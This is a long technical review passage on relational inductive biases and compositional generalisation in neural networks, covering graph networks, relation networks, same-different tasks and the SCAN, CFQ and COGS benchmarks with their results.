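Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, designed a network that predicts how physical objects will move. It takes a list of objects, each with properties such as position, velocity and mass, and a list of the relations between them. One MLP, f_R, computes the effect of one object on another. A second, f_O, uses those effects to predict each object's next velocity:

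eᵢⱼ = f_R(oᵢ, oⱼ, rᵢⱼ)

next velocity of j = f_O(oⱼ, xⱼ, Σᵢ eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢ and oⱼ are the states of the two objects, rᵢⱼ describes their relation (the stiffness of a spring, for example), and xⱼ is any outside influence, such as gravity. The sum covers every object that acts on object j. A sum can have any number of terms in any order, so the trained network accepts any number of objects.

In one experiment, the network learned from simulations of six bodies that attract one another. Six bodies form 30 ordered pairs, so a million training examples gave f_R 30 million instances of one body pulling another. On new six-body scenes, the mean squared error of its predicted velocities was 0.25. An MLP that received the whole scene as one long list had an error of 79, only slightly below the 82 from assuming that every body keeps its current velocity.

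The researchers then changed the number of objects. They had trained the networks on six bodies, six bouncing balls or a string of 15 weights joined by springs.

| Test system | Error if velocity stays constant | Error of a network trained on this size | Error of the network trained on the original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bodies | 45 | 0.21 | 0.052 |
| 12 bodies | 166 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 balls | 0.054 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
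| 9 balls | 0.084 | 0.0019 | 0.004 |
| String of 5 weights | 0.0080 | 0.0030 | 0.00052 |
| String of 30 weights | 0.010 | 0.00066 | 0.00074 |

The six-body network predicted three-body motion better than a network trained on three bodies, perhaps because larger scenes contain more interactions to learn from. With 12 bodies, its error was 50% higher than a 12-body network's, probably because f_O then receives the sum of 11 effects instead of five, and some of those sums are larger than any in training.

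These results are good evidence of generalisation to larger systems, but the masses came from the same range in training and testing. The network also received a perfect list of objects and relations, which a camera does not supply.

### Relation networks

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, applied the idea to images. Their relation network computes

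RN(O) = f(Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ)),

where O is a set of objects, g is an MLP that computes a relation between two of them, and f is an MLP that turns the total into an answer. An ordinary MLP that receives n objects at once would have to learn the same function n² times, once for each pair of input positions.

The main test was CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple solids with questions such as "Is the cube the same material as the cylinder?" The relation network compares objects, so Santoro and colleagues first passed each picture through a convolutional network, or CNN, which slides the same small grids of learned weights across the whole image. This CNN reduced each picture to an 8-by-8 grid, and the relation network treated each of the 64 cells as an object, whether it contained a cube, part of a cube or only background. The function g then processed each of the 4,096 ordered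 pairs of cells together with a code for the question.

The relation network answered 95.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 68.5% for the best earlier model trained on the same information. Santoro and colleagues raised the earlier model's score to 76.6% by tuning it better. In a simpler test with six coloured shapes, a CNN followed by an MLP matched the relation network on questions about a single shape, but reached only 63% on questions about relations between shapes, where the relation network exceeded 94%.

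The CLEVR test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures, so this was interpolation. The result shows that a network learns relations more easily when its structure compares pairs, not that it can extend them to new kinds of object. The focus on pairs also makes patterns of three items, such as ABA, harder to learn. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, found that a relation network did very poorly on these patterns after training on 10,000 problems and needed about ten times as many to learn them.

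### The graph network, step by step

Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, brought these designs and many others into one scheme. Its input is a graph with a list of properties v for each node, a list e for each edge, and a list u for the system as a whole. Each edge runs from a sender to a receiver. Their example is a set of rubber balls joined by springs. The balls are nodes, the springs are edges, and the gravitational field belongs in u. A graph network processes them in six steps:

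1. Update every edge: e′ = φᵉ(e, v_receiver, v_sender, u). For a spring, the result could be the force it exerts on a ball.
2. For each node, add up the updated edges that point to it. This gives the total force on each ball.
3. Update every node: v′ = φᵛ(total from step 2, v, u). This could give the ball's new position and velocity.
4. Add up all the updated edges, for example to find the energy stored in the springs.
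5. Add up all the updated nodes, for example to find the total energy of motion.
6. Update the system's properties: u′ = φᵘ(total from step 4, total from step 5, u). This could give the energy of the whole system.

The three φ functions are learned, usually as MLPs. An average or a maximum can replace each sum, since these also ignore order and accept any number of terms. The output is another graph, so the steps can be repeated. After m rounds, a node has received information from nodes up to m edges away, or from anywhere in the graph if u carries it. The earlier designs use only some of the steps. A relation network uses steps 1, 4 and 6, and a basic interaction network uses steps 1 to 3.

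More familiar networks also contain assumptions about relations, as Battaglia and colleagues pointed out.

| Type of layer | What it relates | Which relations it assumes | What it treats alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, as in an MLP | Individual units | All to all | Nothing |
| Convolutional | Points on a grid | Neighbours | The same pattern at different places |
| Recurrent | Steps in a sequence | Each step and the next | The same event at different times |
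| Graph network | Nodes | Whatever edges the input contains | The same graph with its nodes listed in a different order |

The property in the last column affects how much a network has to learn. Ten planets can be listed in 3,628,800 orders. An MLP that learns to find their centre of mass from one order may have to learn it again for another, while a graph network gives the same answer for every order.

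Attention fits the same scheme, with the elements of a sequence as nodes and a weighted average in place of the sum in step 2. In *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025) prove that standard self-attention assumes a graph in which every element connects to every other. Masked attention, in which each element can draw only on itself and earlier elements, assumes a fixed order. A transformer is therefore a relational model, although it has to learn which connections matter.

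### What the 2018 paper claims

Battaglia and colleagues argue that AI researchers should make compositional generalisation a top priority. They call it combinatorial generalisation and define it as making new inferences, predictions and behaviours from known building blocks. Their central claim is that graph networks "naturally" support it, because they apply the same φ functions to every node and edge, and can therefore process systems that never occurred in training. In the studies they cite, graph networks made accurate predictions for physical systems with half or twice as many objects as in training, controlled simulated bodies with new numbers of joints, and solved logic and optimisation problems of new sizes.

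"Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks" (2018) suggests that relational inductive biases are essential for human-like intelligence, but it does not claim that graph networks are enough. Graph networks cannot tell certain different graphs apart, and graphs are an awkward way to represent recursion or "repeat until" instructions. In 2018, nobody had a reliable method for extracting separate objects from an image.

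The argument from shared functions is strongest for new arrangements and numbers of familiar parts. Even then, a network that accepts a larger graph may still answer incorrectly, and why graph networks give correct answers on larger inputs for some algorithms became a separate line of research after 2020. The functions also share what they learn only across nodes, not across the values of a node's features. If each colour has its own input unit and no training object is green, φ can fail on green objects for the same reason that Marcus's networks failed on the last digit.

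### Matrix puzzles with rules held out

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) used puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, to test how far a relation network could generalise. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the network has to choose it from eight candidates. A program built each puzzle from between one and four of 29 possible triples, each made up of a rule, a kind of object and an attribute. With the triple "progression, shape, colour", for instance, the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along a row or column.

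Their model put each candidate into the grid in turn, used a relation network to score all pairs of pictures, and chose the candidate with the highest score. When the training and test puzzles followed the same distribution, it was right 62.6% of the time. The best standard image network, ResNet-50, scored 42.0%. Guessing gives 12.5%, but a network that received only the eight candidates scored 22.4% by exploiting regularities in the answers.

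For the other tests, Barrett and colleagues retrained the model with something withheld from training. The middle column below shows its accuracy on new puzzles of the kind used in training.

| What is new in the test puzzles | Accuracy without the novelty | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Sizes or shades between those in training | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Pairs of attributes that never had rules together | 46.7% | 27.2% |
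| Pairs of triples that never occurred together | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Whole triples | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Sizes or shades beyond the training range | 69.3% | 17.2% |

The tests may differ in difficulty, so the drop within each row is more informative than comparing final scores. Drops range from 15 percentage points for intermediate values to 52 for values beyond the training range. Barrett and colleagues call the test on intermediate values interpolation, although these values also lie outside the training support.

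The model could partly recombine familiar triples, but it could rarely apply a familiar rule to an attribute that had never followed a rule in training. A person who can apply a rule to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. The relation network applies the same g to every pair of pictures, but nothing in its design makes it share a rule across attributes. Errors on values outside the training range may also come from perception, because the CNN that processes each picture had never received such large or dark shapes.

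Barrett and colleagues also trained a version of the model to name the rules, objects and attributes in each puzzle. This helped it combine rules in new ways, raising accuracy from 41.9% to 56.3% on new pairs of triples and from 27.2% to 51.7% on new pairs of attributes. But accuracy barely changed on new triples, at 20.1%, and fell slightly beyond the training range, to 15.5%.

Two years later, Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, raised accuracy from 62.6% to 98.0% on the puzzles with nothing withheld from training. They did this by stacking several relational layers and changing how the network encodes magnitudes. Relational networks can therefore do much better than the original score on familiar puzzles, but the new score still measures interpolation.

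### Same or different?

Whether two things are the same doesn't depend on what they are, since two blue triangles match just as two red circles do. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that this makes sameness the simplest question about an image that goes beyond its features. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine CNNs on each of 23 problems made from line drawings, with a million training images per problem. The CNNs learned many of the problems about spatial relations, such as whether the largest of three shapes is in the middle, but did consistently worse on problems about sameness. On the hardest, which asks whether one shape is a mirror image of the other, the best network scored close to chance. People learn that rule from about six examples, according to *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci,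 Kim and Serre, 2018).

The drawings varied from problem to problem, which might have explained the difference. Kim and colleagues therefore made images that worked for two tasks. Each image contained small random patterns of black and white squares. In one task, a CNN had to judge whether two patterns were identical, and in the other, whether they were arranged horizontally or vertically. The CNN quickly learned the arrangement task in every run. On the sameness task, more than half the runs never rose above chance when images were more than 60 pixels wide, even after 20 million examples. Enlarging the patterns from 3-by-3 to 7-by-7 squares made little difference, although it increased the number of possible patterns from 512 to more than 500 trillion.

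The CNN was therefore not memorising individual patterns. Ricci and colleagues proposed that it learned "subtraction templates", with positive weights in one region and negative weights in another, so that identical patterns cancel out. The networks of Geiger and colleagues also used opposite weights to recognise equality, but they always received the two items through the same inputs. In an image, the items can be anywhere, so a CNN would need a different template for each relative placement. An image three times as wide allows nearly ten times as many placements, which would explain why width mattered and pattern size did not.

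A relation network also struggled and tended to overfit to the features of particular items. Its objects were cells of a grid, which need not line up with the patterns. When Kim and colleagues gave a network each pattern in a separate input channel, it learned the task easily. The difficulty was separating the objects, a step for which Battaglia and colleagues had no reliable method. Webb and colleagues later gave a relation network one symbol at a time, already separated. It could judge sameness for new symbols if it had trained on enough others, but not if it had trained on only a handful. This weakness led to designs with a relational bottleneck, in which later stages receive only the relations between items.

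Kim and colleagues concluded that recognising sameness probably depends on feedback processes such as attention and working memory. Funke and colleagues (2021) noted in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that other researchers had cited the study as evidence that networks without feedback cannot learn sameness at all. That broader claim was wrong. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* (2021) describes experiments from 2019 in which larger CNNs, first trained to classify photographs, passed 95% on four of the sameness problems, including the mirror-image one, though they needed 400,000 training images.

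But in 2022, Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found that such success did not carry over well to images of a different style. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports their result and offers meta-learning as a remedy. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones.

### Pretrained vision models

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, obtained strong transfer between image styles without a specialised relational design. They used a CNN and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and applies attention to them. They started some copies with random weights and others with weights pretrained on labelled photographs or through CLIP, which trains a network to match 400 million images with their captions.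 They then trained each copy on 6,400 pairs of objects in one style and tested it on new objects in all four styles.

The table gives the median accuracy of the CLIP vision transformer over five runs, in per cent.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
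| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

After training on squiggles, the model averaged 97.8% on the other three styles, although one of the five runs did much worse. CLIP vision transformers were also 80% to 90% accurate on realistic images of three-dimensional objects, even when matching objects faced different ways and so differed in their pixels.

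Training on coloured shapes or photographs gave no such result, and the model performed at chance on squiggles. It had apparently learned to compare colour and texture when these were available. After training on coloured shapes, it called two objects "same" 89% of the time when they matched in colour and texture but not in shape. After training on plain grey shapes, it did so 2% of the time. Both rules fit their training examples, so the choice of examples determined which rule for sameness the model learned.

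The results show that a network can generalise sameness to new kinds of image without a purpose-built relational module. Relational structure may still matter, because attention compares every patch with every other from the first layer, while a CNN can compare distant patches only in its later layers. The CLIP-trained CNN averaged 83.9% on new styles after training on squiggles, 14 points below the transformer. Attention alone was not enough, since transformers that started with random weights stayed at chance on squiggles.

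It is also unclear how new the test images were. They differed in style from the 6,400 training images, but the 400 million images used to train CLIP may have included similar ones, and the model may have learned something about sameness from captions with words such as "same" or "two of". Elman had raised a similar doubt about the syllables in the infant experiments. Even so, infants under a year old can generalise sameness from fewer than ten examples in an experiment, and Tartaglini and colleagues acknowledge that their models need far more data.

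## Since 2018: tests on new combinations of known words, and the models built to pass them

Understanding a sentence usually involves several rules at once, whereas judging whether two things are the same involves one relation. Sentences were also Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example of systematicity. By 2017 recurrent networks dominated machine translation, even though most sentences in any language occur only once. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) asked whether these networks had learned rules or were only recombining familiar phrases.

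### SCAN

Lake and Baroni's test, SCAN, uses commands made from 13 simple English words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence made from six possible actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" repeats an action three times. "Around right" means turning right and then acting, four times, so "jump around right" takes eight actions. "And" joins two commands in order, while "after" reverses them. The grammar allows 20,910 commands, none longer than nine words.

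Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of a model made of two recurrent networks on each of four held-out splits. An encoder turns the command into a list of numbers, and a decoder uses that list to produce the actions one at a time.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
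| New verb, "jump" | "Jump" alone, and every command without "jump" | "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and every command without it | "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |

The random split was easy even with little data. A network trained on 4% of the commands, about 840, was right on 93% of the rest.

A network that never trains on "turn left twice" still has to produce the LTURN action for "walk left" and many other commands, so it learns how that action fits into longer sequences. It gets no such practice with JUMP, which occurs in training only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni also compared the encoder's representations of different commands, on a scale where 1 means that two point in the same direction. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk", but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. The failure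 on "jump" resembles the one Marcus described, in which training on some items does not help with an item that has its own separate weights.

Accuracy rose gradually as training included more commands that combined "jump" with other words, reaching 38.3% with eight such commands and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had learned the rule "x twice means do x, then x again" would need no such examples.

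The "jump" test may not be fair. A person already knows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, but nothing in the training data shows this, as Lake and Baroni acknowledged. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni's small translation experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" and its French translation to a set of English–French sentence pairs. The position of "daxy" suggests that it is an adjective, yet the network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing it, which included "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions.

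The length split tests networks on both longer action sequences and new combinations of words. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so part of the problem was stopping at the right point. But the split also keeps some combinations out of training, such as "jump around right thrice", which takes 24 actions, too many for any training command.

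Other types of network did better on "jump" without mastering the grammar. A convolutional network reached 69.2%, according to a comparison in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022), but scored zero on the length test. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the convolutional network's errors were unsystematic, which suggests that it had not fully learned any of the rules.

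### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

SCAN's designers chose by hand what to withhold from training. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure how novel a test set is and then maximise that novelty. Its dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, people and companies. The task is to translate each question into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each. SCAN needs only 38 rules under the same system.

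Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A good test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", because its atoms all occurred in training but some of its compounds did not. To compare two sets of questions, let pₖ be the share of compound k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The divergence between the sets is

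D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α).

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no compounds in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.1 for compounds, so the measure depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. If every test question used a compound that made up 1% of the training set, the divergence would be 1 − 0.01^0.1, or about 0.37. If the compound were absent from training, it would be 1. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which makes the measure more sensitive to differences in frequency and would give 0.9 in the 1% example.

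An algorithm then divides the questions so that compound divergence is as high as possible while atom divergence stays at or below 0.02. The three splits it produced have a compound divergence of about 0.7. After training on about 96,000 questions, two versions of the transformer and a recurrent network scored 97% to 99% on a random split but averaged only 15% to 19% on these three. Their most common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, when asked about someone who "executive produced and edited" three films, the best model left out "executive produced".

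Across many splits with different divergences, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained only 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the accuracy of models built specifically for compositional generalisation also falls as divergence rises. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extended the measure to questions not generated by a program, by defining the compounds from the database queries instead of from generation rules.

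### COGS: new words and new structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, objected that splits like CFQ's need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. Their test has 21 kinds of gap between training and test sentences, each based on something English speakers can do. In one, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and in the test as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". For each sentence, the model must produce a formula that represents who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), where x₁ is the cat and x₂ is the act of smiling.

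A transformer and two recurrent networks scored 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence but only 16% to 35% on the generalisation set. Kim and Linzen found that nearly all the successes on that set were lexical cases, in which a familiar word appeared in a familiar structure where it had not occurred before. Accuracy was at or near zero on structural cases, in which the sentence structure itself was new. For example, the training sentences contained phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the models could not interpret them as subjects. After training on sentences with up to two levels of nesting, the models also failed on sentences with three to 12 levels, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". People can understand at least three to five levels.

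A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Giving the models 100 training examples of each restricted word instead of one improved only lexical generalisation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) explains the difference by pointing out that the lexical cases amount to filling in fixed templates. A model can get a high overall score on COGS and still fail completely on new structures, because 18 of the 21 cases are lexical.

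Models may find COGS difficult partly because of its output format. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the format that strongly affect scores, and argues that this undermines COGS as a test of whether models can work out meanings.

### What designers built into the specialised models

Researchers soon produced models that did much better on SCAN. The most informative way to compare them is by how much of SCAN's grammar each designer supplied.

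Jacob Andreas used data augmentation. His method finds fragments that occur in similar contexts and swaps them to make new training examples, which can include commands missing from the original data. It assumes only that such fragments are interchangeable. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) instead changed the network to process the arrangement of words separately from their meanings. Lake tried meta-learning in 2019, training a network on many versions of SCAN in which the verbs had swapped meanings while "twice", "after" and the other rules stayed the same.

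Two models combined a neural network with a symbolic program. Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a network to write a whole grammar from examples of its use. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, trained one to operate a small symbolic machine. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The "around right" split leaves that phrase out of the training data but includes "around left" and both words separately.

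| Method | "Jump" | "Around right" | Length | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | 87 | 82 | – | A procedure for swapping fragments |
| Separate syntax and meaning | 78.4 | 28.9 | 15.2 | Two pathways in the network |
| Lake's meta-learning | 99.95 | 98.7 | 16.6 | Practice with SCAN's own rules |
| Grammar writing | 100 | 100 | 100 | A format for rules and a family of grammars that includes SCAN's |
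| Stack machine | 100 | 100 | 100 | Seven operations, a way to group words, and lessons ordered by length |

The model of Nye and colleagues works by guessing and checking. Its network takes 100 examples from the SCAN training set and proposes a list of rules, such as "x twice → [x] [x]", where the brackets mean "translate this part too". A program applies the rules to the examples. If any answer is wrong, the network proposes another list, and after 20 seconds without success the model switches to a new set of 100 examples. The right list of rules works for commands of any length. The search is essential, because the network's single best guess never scored above 15%.

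Nye and colleagues trained their network on millions of randomly generated grammars without telling it which one was SCAN's. They changed the generator in two ways so that SCAN's grammar was one of the possibilities. One change let a word translate to nothing, as "turn" does. Choosing the right grammar was still difficult, since random sampling and systematic enumeration solved almost no commands. When Nye and colleagues trained Lake's meta-learning method on the same broad range of grammars, its accuracy fell below 1%. Much of its earlier success had depended on training with SCAN's own rules.

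The grammar-writing approach also worked outside SCAN. Nye and colleagues designed a family of rules for number words after studying English, Spanish and Chinese. The model then learned from basic number words and a few combinations to convert number words in other languages to integers. Its accuracy was 100% for Japanese, Italian and Korean, but only 75.5% for French and 69.5% for Vietnamese.

Chen and colleagues' machine keeps partial results on a stack, a list whose latest item is handled first. One operation takes in the next word, another replaces a word with its actions, and others join sequences or set one aside while the machine works on another. A neural network chooses each operation based on the next word and the latest partial results. Long commands cause no difficulty because the network never has to take in a whole command at once.

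Grouping words into categories mattered as much as the stack. The system puts two words in the same category if commands containing them need the same operations, and so learns that "thrice" works like "twice". Without categories, two of five runs were perfect, but the other three scored about 20% on the length test. Those three could apply "thrice" to "right" first in "jump around right thrice", which gives 16 actions instead of 24. The training set doesn't rule this out because it never includes that command.

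These models provide something Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for, a mechanism that makes systematic behaviour unavoidable once the rules are in place, but a designer has to anticipate the kind of rule. The stack machine scored about zero on PCFG, a test that involves copying, reversing and otherwise editing strings of symbols, while the later system in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* scored 100% on both PCFG and SCAN. *Compositional Program Generation for Few-Shot Systematic Generalization* (2023) requires the most from the designer. It assumes that the types of words and the grammar's rules are already known, and its model learns only what each rule does to the output. A perfect score from such a system is evidence that the rules are easy to apply once known, but is little evidence of whether a network can discover them.

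### Ordinary transformers with different settings

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, suspected that the ordinary networks had failed partly because researchers had trained them badly. The original COGS transformer was trained with early stopping, a standard technique that ends training when performance on a validation set stops improving. The validation set contained only familiar kinds of sentence, and the model soon became almost perfect on these, so training stopped while its performance on new combinations was still rising. Turning off early stopping alone raised accuracy on the generalisation set from 35% to 65%. Other adjustments, such as rescaling the numbers that encode word positions, brought it to 81%.

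The original results also depended on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of examples. When Csordás and colleagues changed the seed, the original model's accuracy fell to 2.5%.

Two design changes helped transformers handle longer sequences. Relative position encoding represents the distance between two words instead of each word's position in the sequence, so the network is less likely to associate the end of an answer with a particular position. A universal transformer reuses the same weights in every layer, so a step learned in one layer is available in all of them. With both changes, accuracy on PCFG's test of longer sequences rose from 50% to 85%.

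On SCAN, the same combination scored 100% when the training commands included outputs of up to 26 actions, but only 20% at the original limit of 22. About 80% of the original test consists of combinations that this limit removes from training altogether. Csordás and colleagues had largely solved the problem of when to stop, but not that of new combinations. Results on CFQ suggest the same, since average accuracy on its three hardest splits rose only from 19% to 20%.

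The 81% result is harder to interpret because Csordás and colleagues chose settings using results on COGS's generalisation set, as the benchmark has no separate validation set of new combinations. Keysers and colleagues had warned against using test data this way because it reveals which kind of generalisation the test requires. The objection applies less to the rise to 65%, which involved only longer training. Either way, the early scores were a poor guide to what transformers could do, and models that were indistinguishable on familiar sentences differed greatly on new ones.

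### Breaking a command into smaller ones

Large language models made it possible to attempt SCAN without further training. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 a prompt with eight examples of how to split a command into simpler ones. From these, the model splits "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them one by one, using 14 example translations, and each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next.

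This method solved 99.7% of SCAN's length split. The score was 16.2% when the same 14 translations were given with their reasoning written out but without the splitting step. Two other OpenAI models scored 76.0% and 60.7% with the splitting step, so the method also depends on a capable model.

Zhou and colleagues say they meant their examples to cover the whole meaning of SCAN's commands. The examples include "jump left", so the prompt doesn't withhold combinations with "jump" either. The prompt illustrated every rule and showed how to split a command into parts, and the model then had to apply the rules to longer commands. This is real length generalisation, but it's an easier problem than discovering the rules from data with gaps. Accuracy still fell with length on a task that involves joining the last letters of a list of words, from 94% with four words to 74% with 12. The fall was larger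 without splitting, from 84% to 32%.

In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues adapted the method to CFQ and COGS. Natural sentences are harder to break into parts, so the researchers wrote a series of prompts that lead the model through a grammatical analysis. A search procedure then picks examples whose structure matches parts of the new sentence. Accuracy was 95.0% on CFQ's hardest splits, using a pool of 1,000 examples, about 1% of the training set. The previous best was 90.9%, from a model that learns how phrases recombine. On COGS, accuracy was 99.2%.

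The model could achieve most of this success without the grammatical prompts. On 500 questions from one of the CFQ splits, it scored 94.4% with the full method. With ordinary examples and no intermediate steps, it scored 80.8% when the final answer was chosen by a vote among several attempts. Pretraining on text and code had evidently supplied much of what the early networks lacked. But pretraining alone was not enough for smaller models. T5-base, a pretrained transformer from Google, averaged 34.6% on the same three splits after training on the full CFQ data.

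T5-base scored much higher on COGS, at 89.8%, and data augmentation raised this to 99.5%. However, those scores and the 99.2% come from a version of COGS with simpler output formulas that omit the numbered variables. They are not directly comparable with the 81% from Csordás and colleagues, and *ReCOGS* suggests that the format matters.

A pretrained model may also have seen the test material before. Drozdov and colleagues argue that this does not explain their results, since a model that had memorised the answers should not need help splitting up the questions. This rules out simple recall of whole answers, but the model may still have seen similar queries, or many of the combinations missing from CFQ's training set.

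### Practice at learning new grammars

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Nature, 2023), Lake and Baroni returned to meta-learning with a standard transformer. They wanted to compare it with people on a task where knowledge of English would not help, so they used invented words that stand for coloured circles or for ways to arrange them. "Dax" might mean a red circle, while "kiki" between two phrases reverses their order. People studied 14 examples and then had to produce the right circles for ten new phrases.

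The transformer trained on a long series of such tasks, called episodes. Each had its own randomly generated grammar, a set of study examples and some new phrases to interpret. A word that meant red in one episode could mean blue in the next, so memorising meanings did not help. To succeed in every episode, the network had to infer the meanings and rules from the study examples and then combine them, which in Ord's terms was learning to generalise.

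On the human task, 80.7% of the answers from 25 people followed the rules, and the transformer did about as well. When Nye and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method, it scored only 25%, while their own grammar-writing model scored 98.75%, well above people. The transformer also made mistakes similar to those characteristic of people, such as translating each word as one circle and ignoring the rules. This was partly by design, since Lake and Baroni were not aiming for a perfect score and some of the answers it learned from imitated those mistakes.

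Meta-learning trained the network on versions of SCAN and COGS in which words had swapped meanings. The network's error rate then fell below 1% on SCAN's new-word splits and on the lexical cases in COGS, but it failed on SCAN's length split and on new sentence structures in COGS. Its training had given it practice with new combinations of words, but not with longer outputs or new structures.

Woydt and colleagues (2025) center their criticism on this limitation in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They argue that the method works, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning, and conclude that no neural network has yet learned human-like systematic compositionality. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They accept that new architectures alone do not make networks systematic and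 that small changes in wording can still have unexpected effects. But they argue that people are not perfectly systematic either, and that networks with the right practice describe human answers better than purely symbolic models do. They also point out that people have plenty of experience with symbolic systems, so a network's practice with artificial grammars is not obviously an unfair advantage.

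The two sides agree on most of the results but disagree about whether a learner that needs practice with a family of grammars can count as systematic. Practice may be acceptable in a model of human behaviour if people have something equivalent. The criticism is stronger if the claim is about general ability, because a person who has learned "twice" and "around" can use them in a longer command without practising on long commands.

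### Rewards for whole answers

Most of the networks described so far learned to predict each part of the correct output in turn. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested whether rewarding complete answers works better. They took two open language models, Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 7 billion, and first trained each in the ordinary way. The model then produced eight answers to every training input. In the simplest version, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it was entirely right and 0 otherwise. Training made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

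advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ their standard deviation.

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that input.

The gains were consistent but modest. The table shows Llama's accuracies in per cent under the simple reward and under one that also gave partial credit for the right elements and the right structure.

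| Test | Ordinary training | Simple reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| CFQ, average of the hardest splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 |

Fu and Liu examined models' wrong answers on CFQ and another set of database questions. After ordinary training, the wrong answers contained more fragments common in the training data, which suggests that the models were copying familiar patterns. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency.

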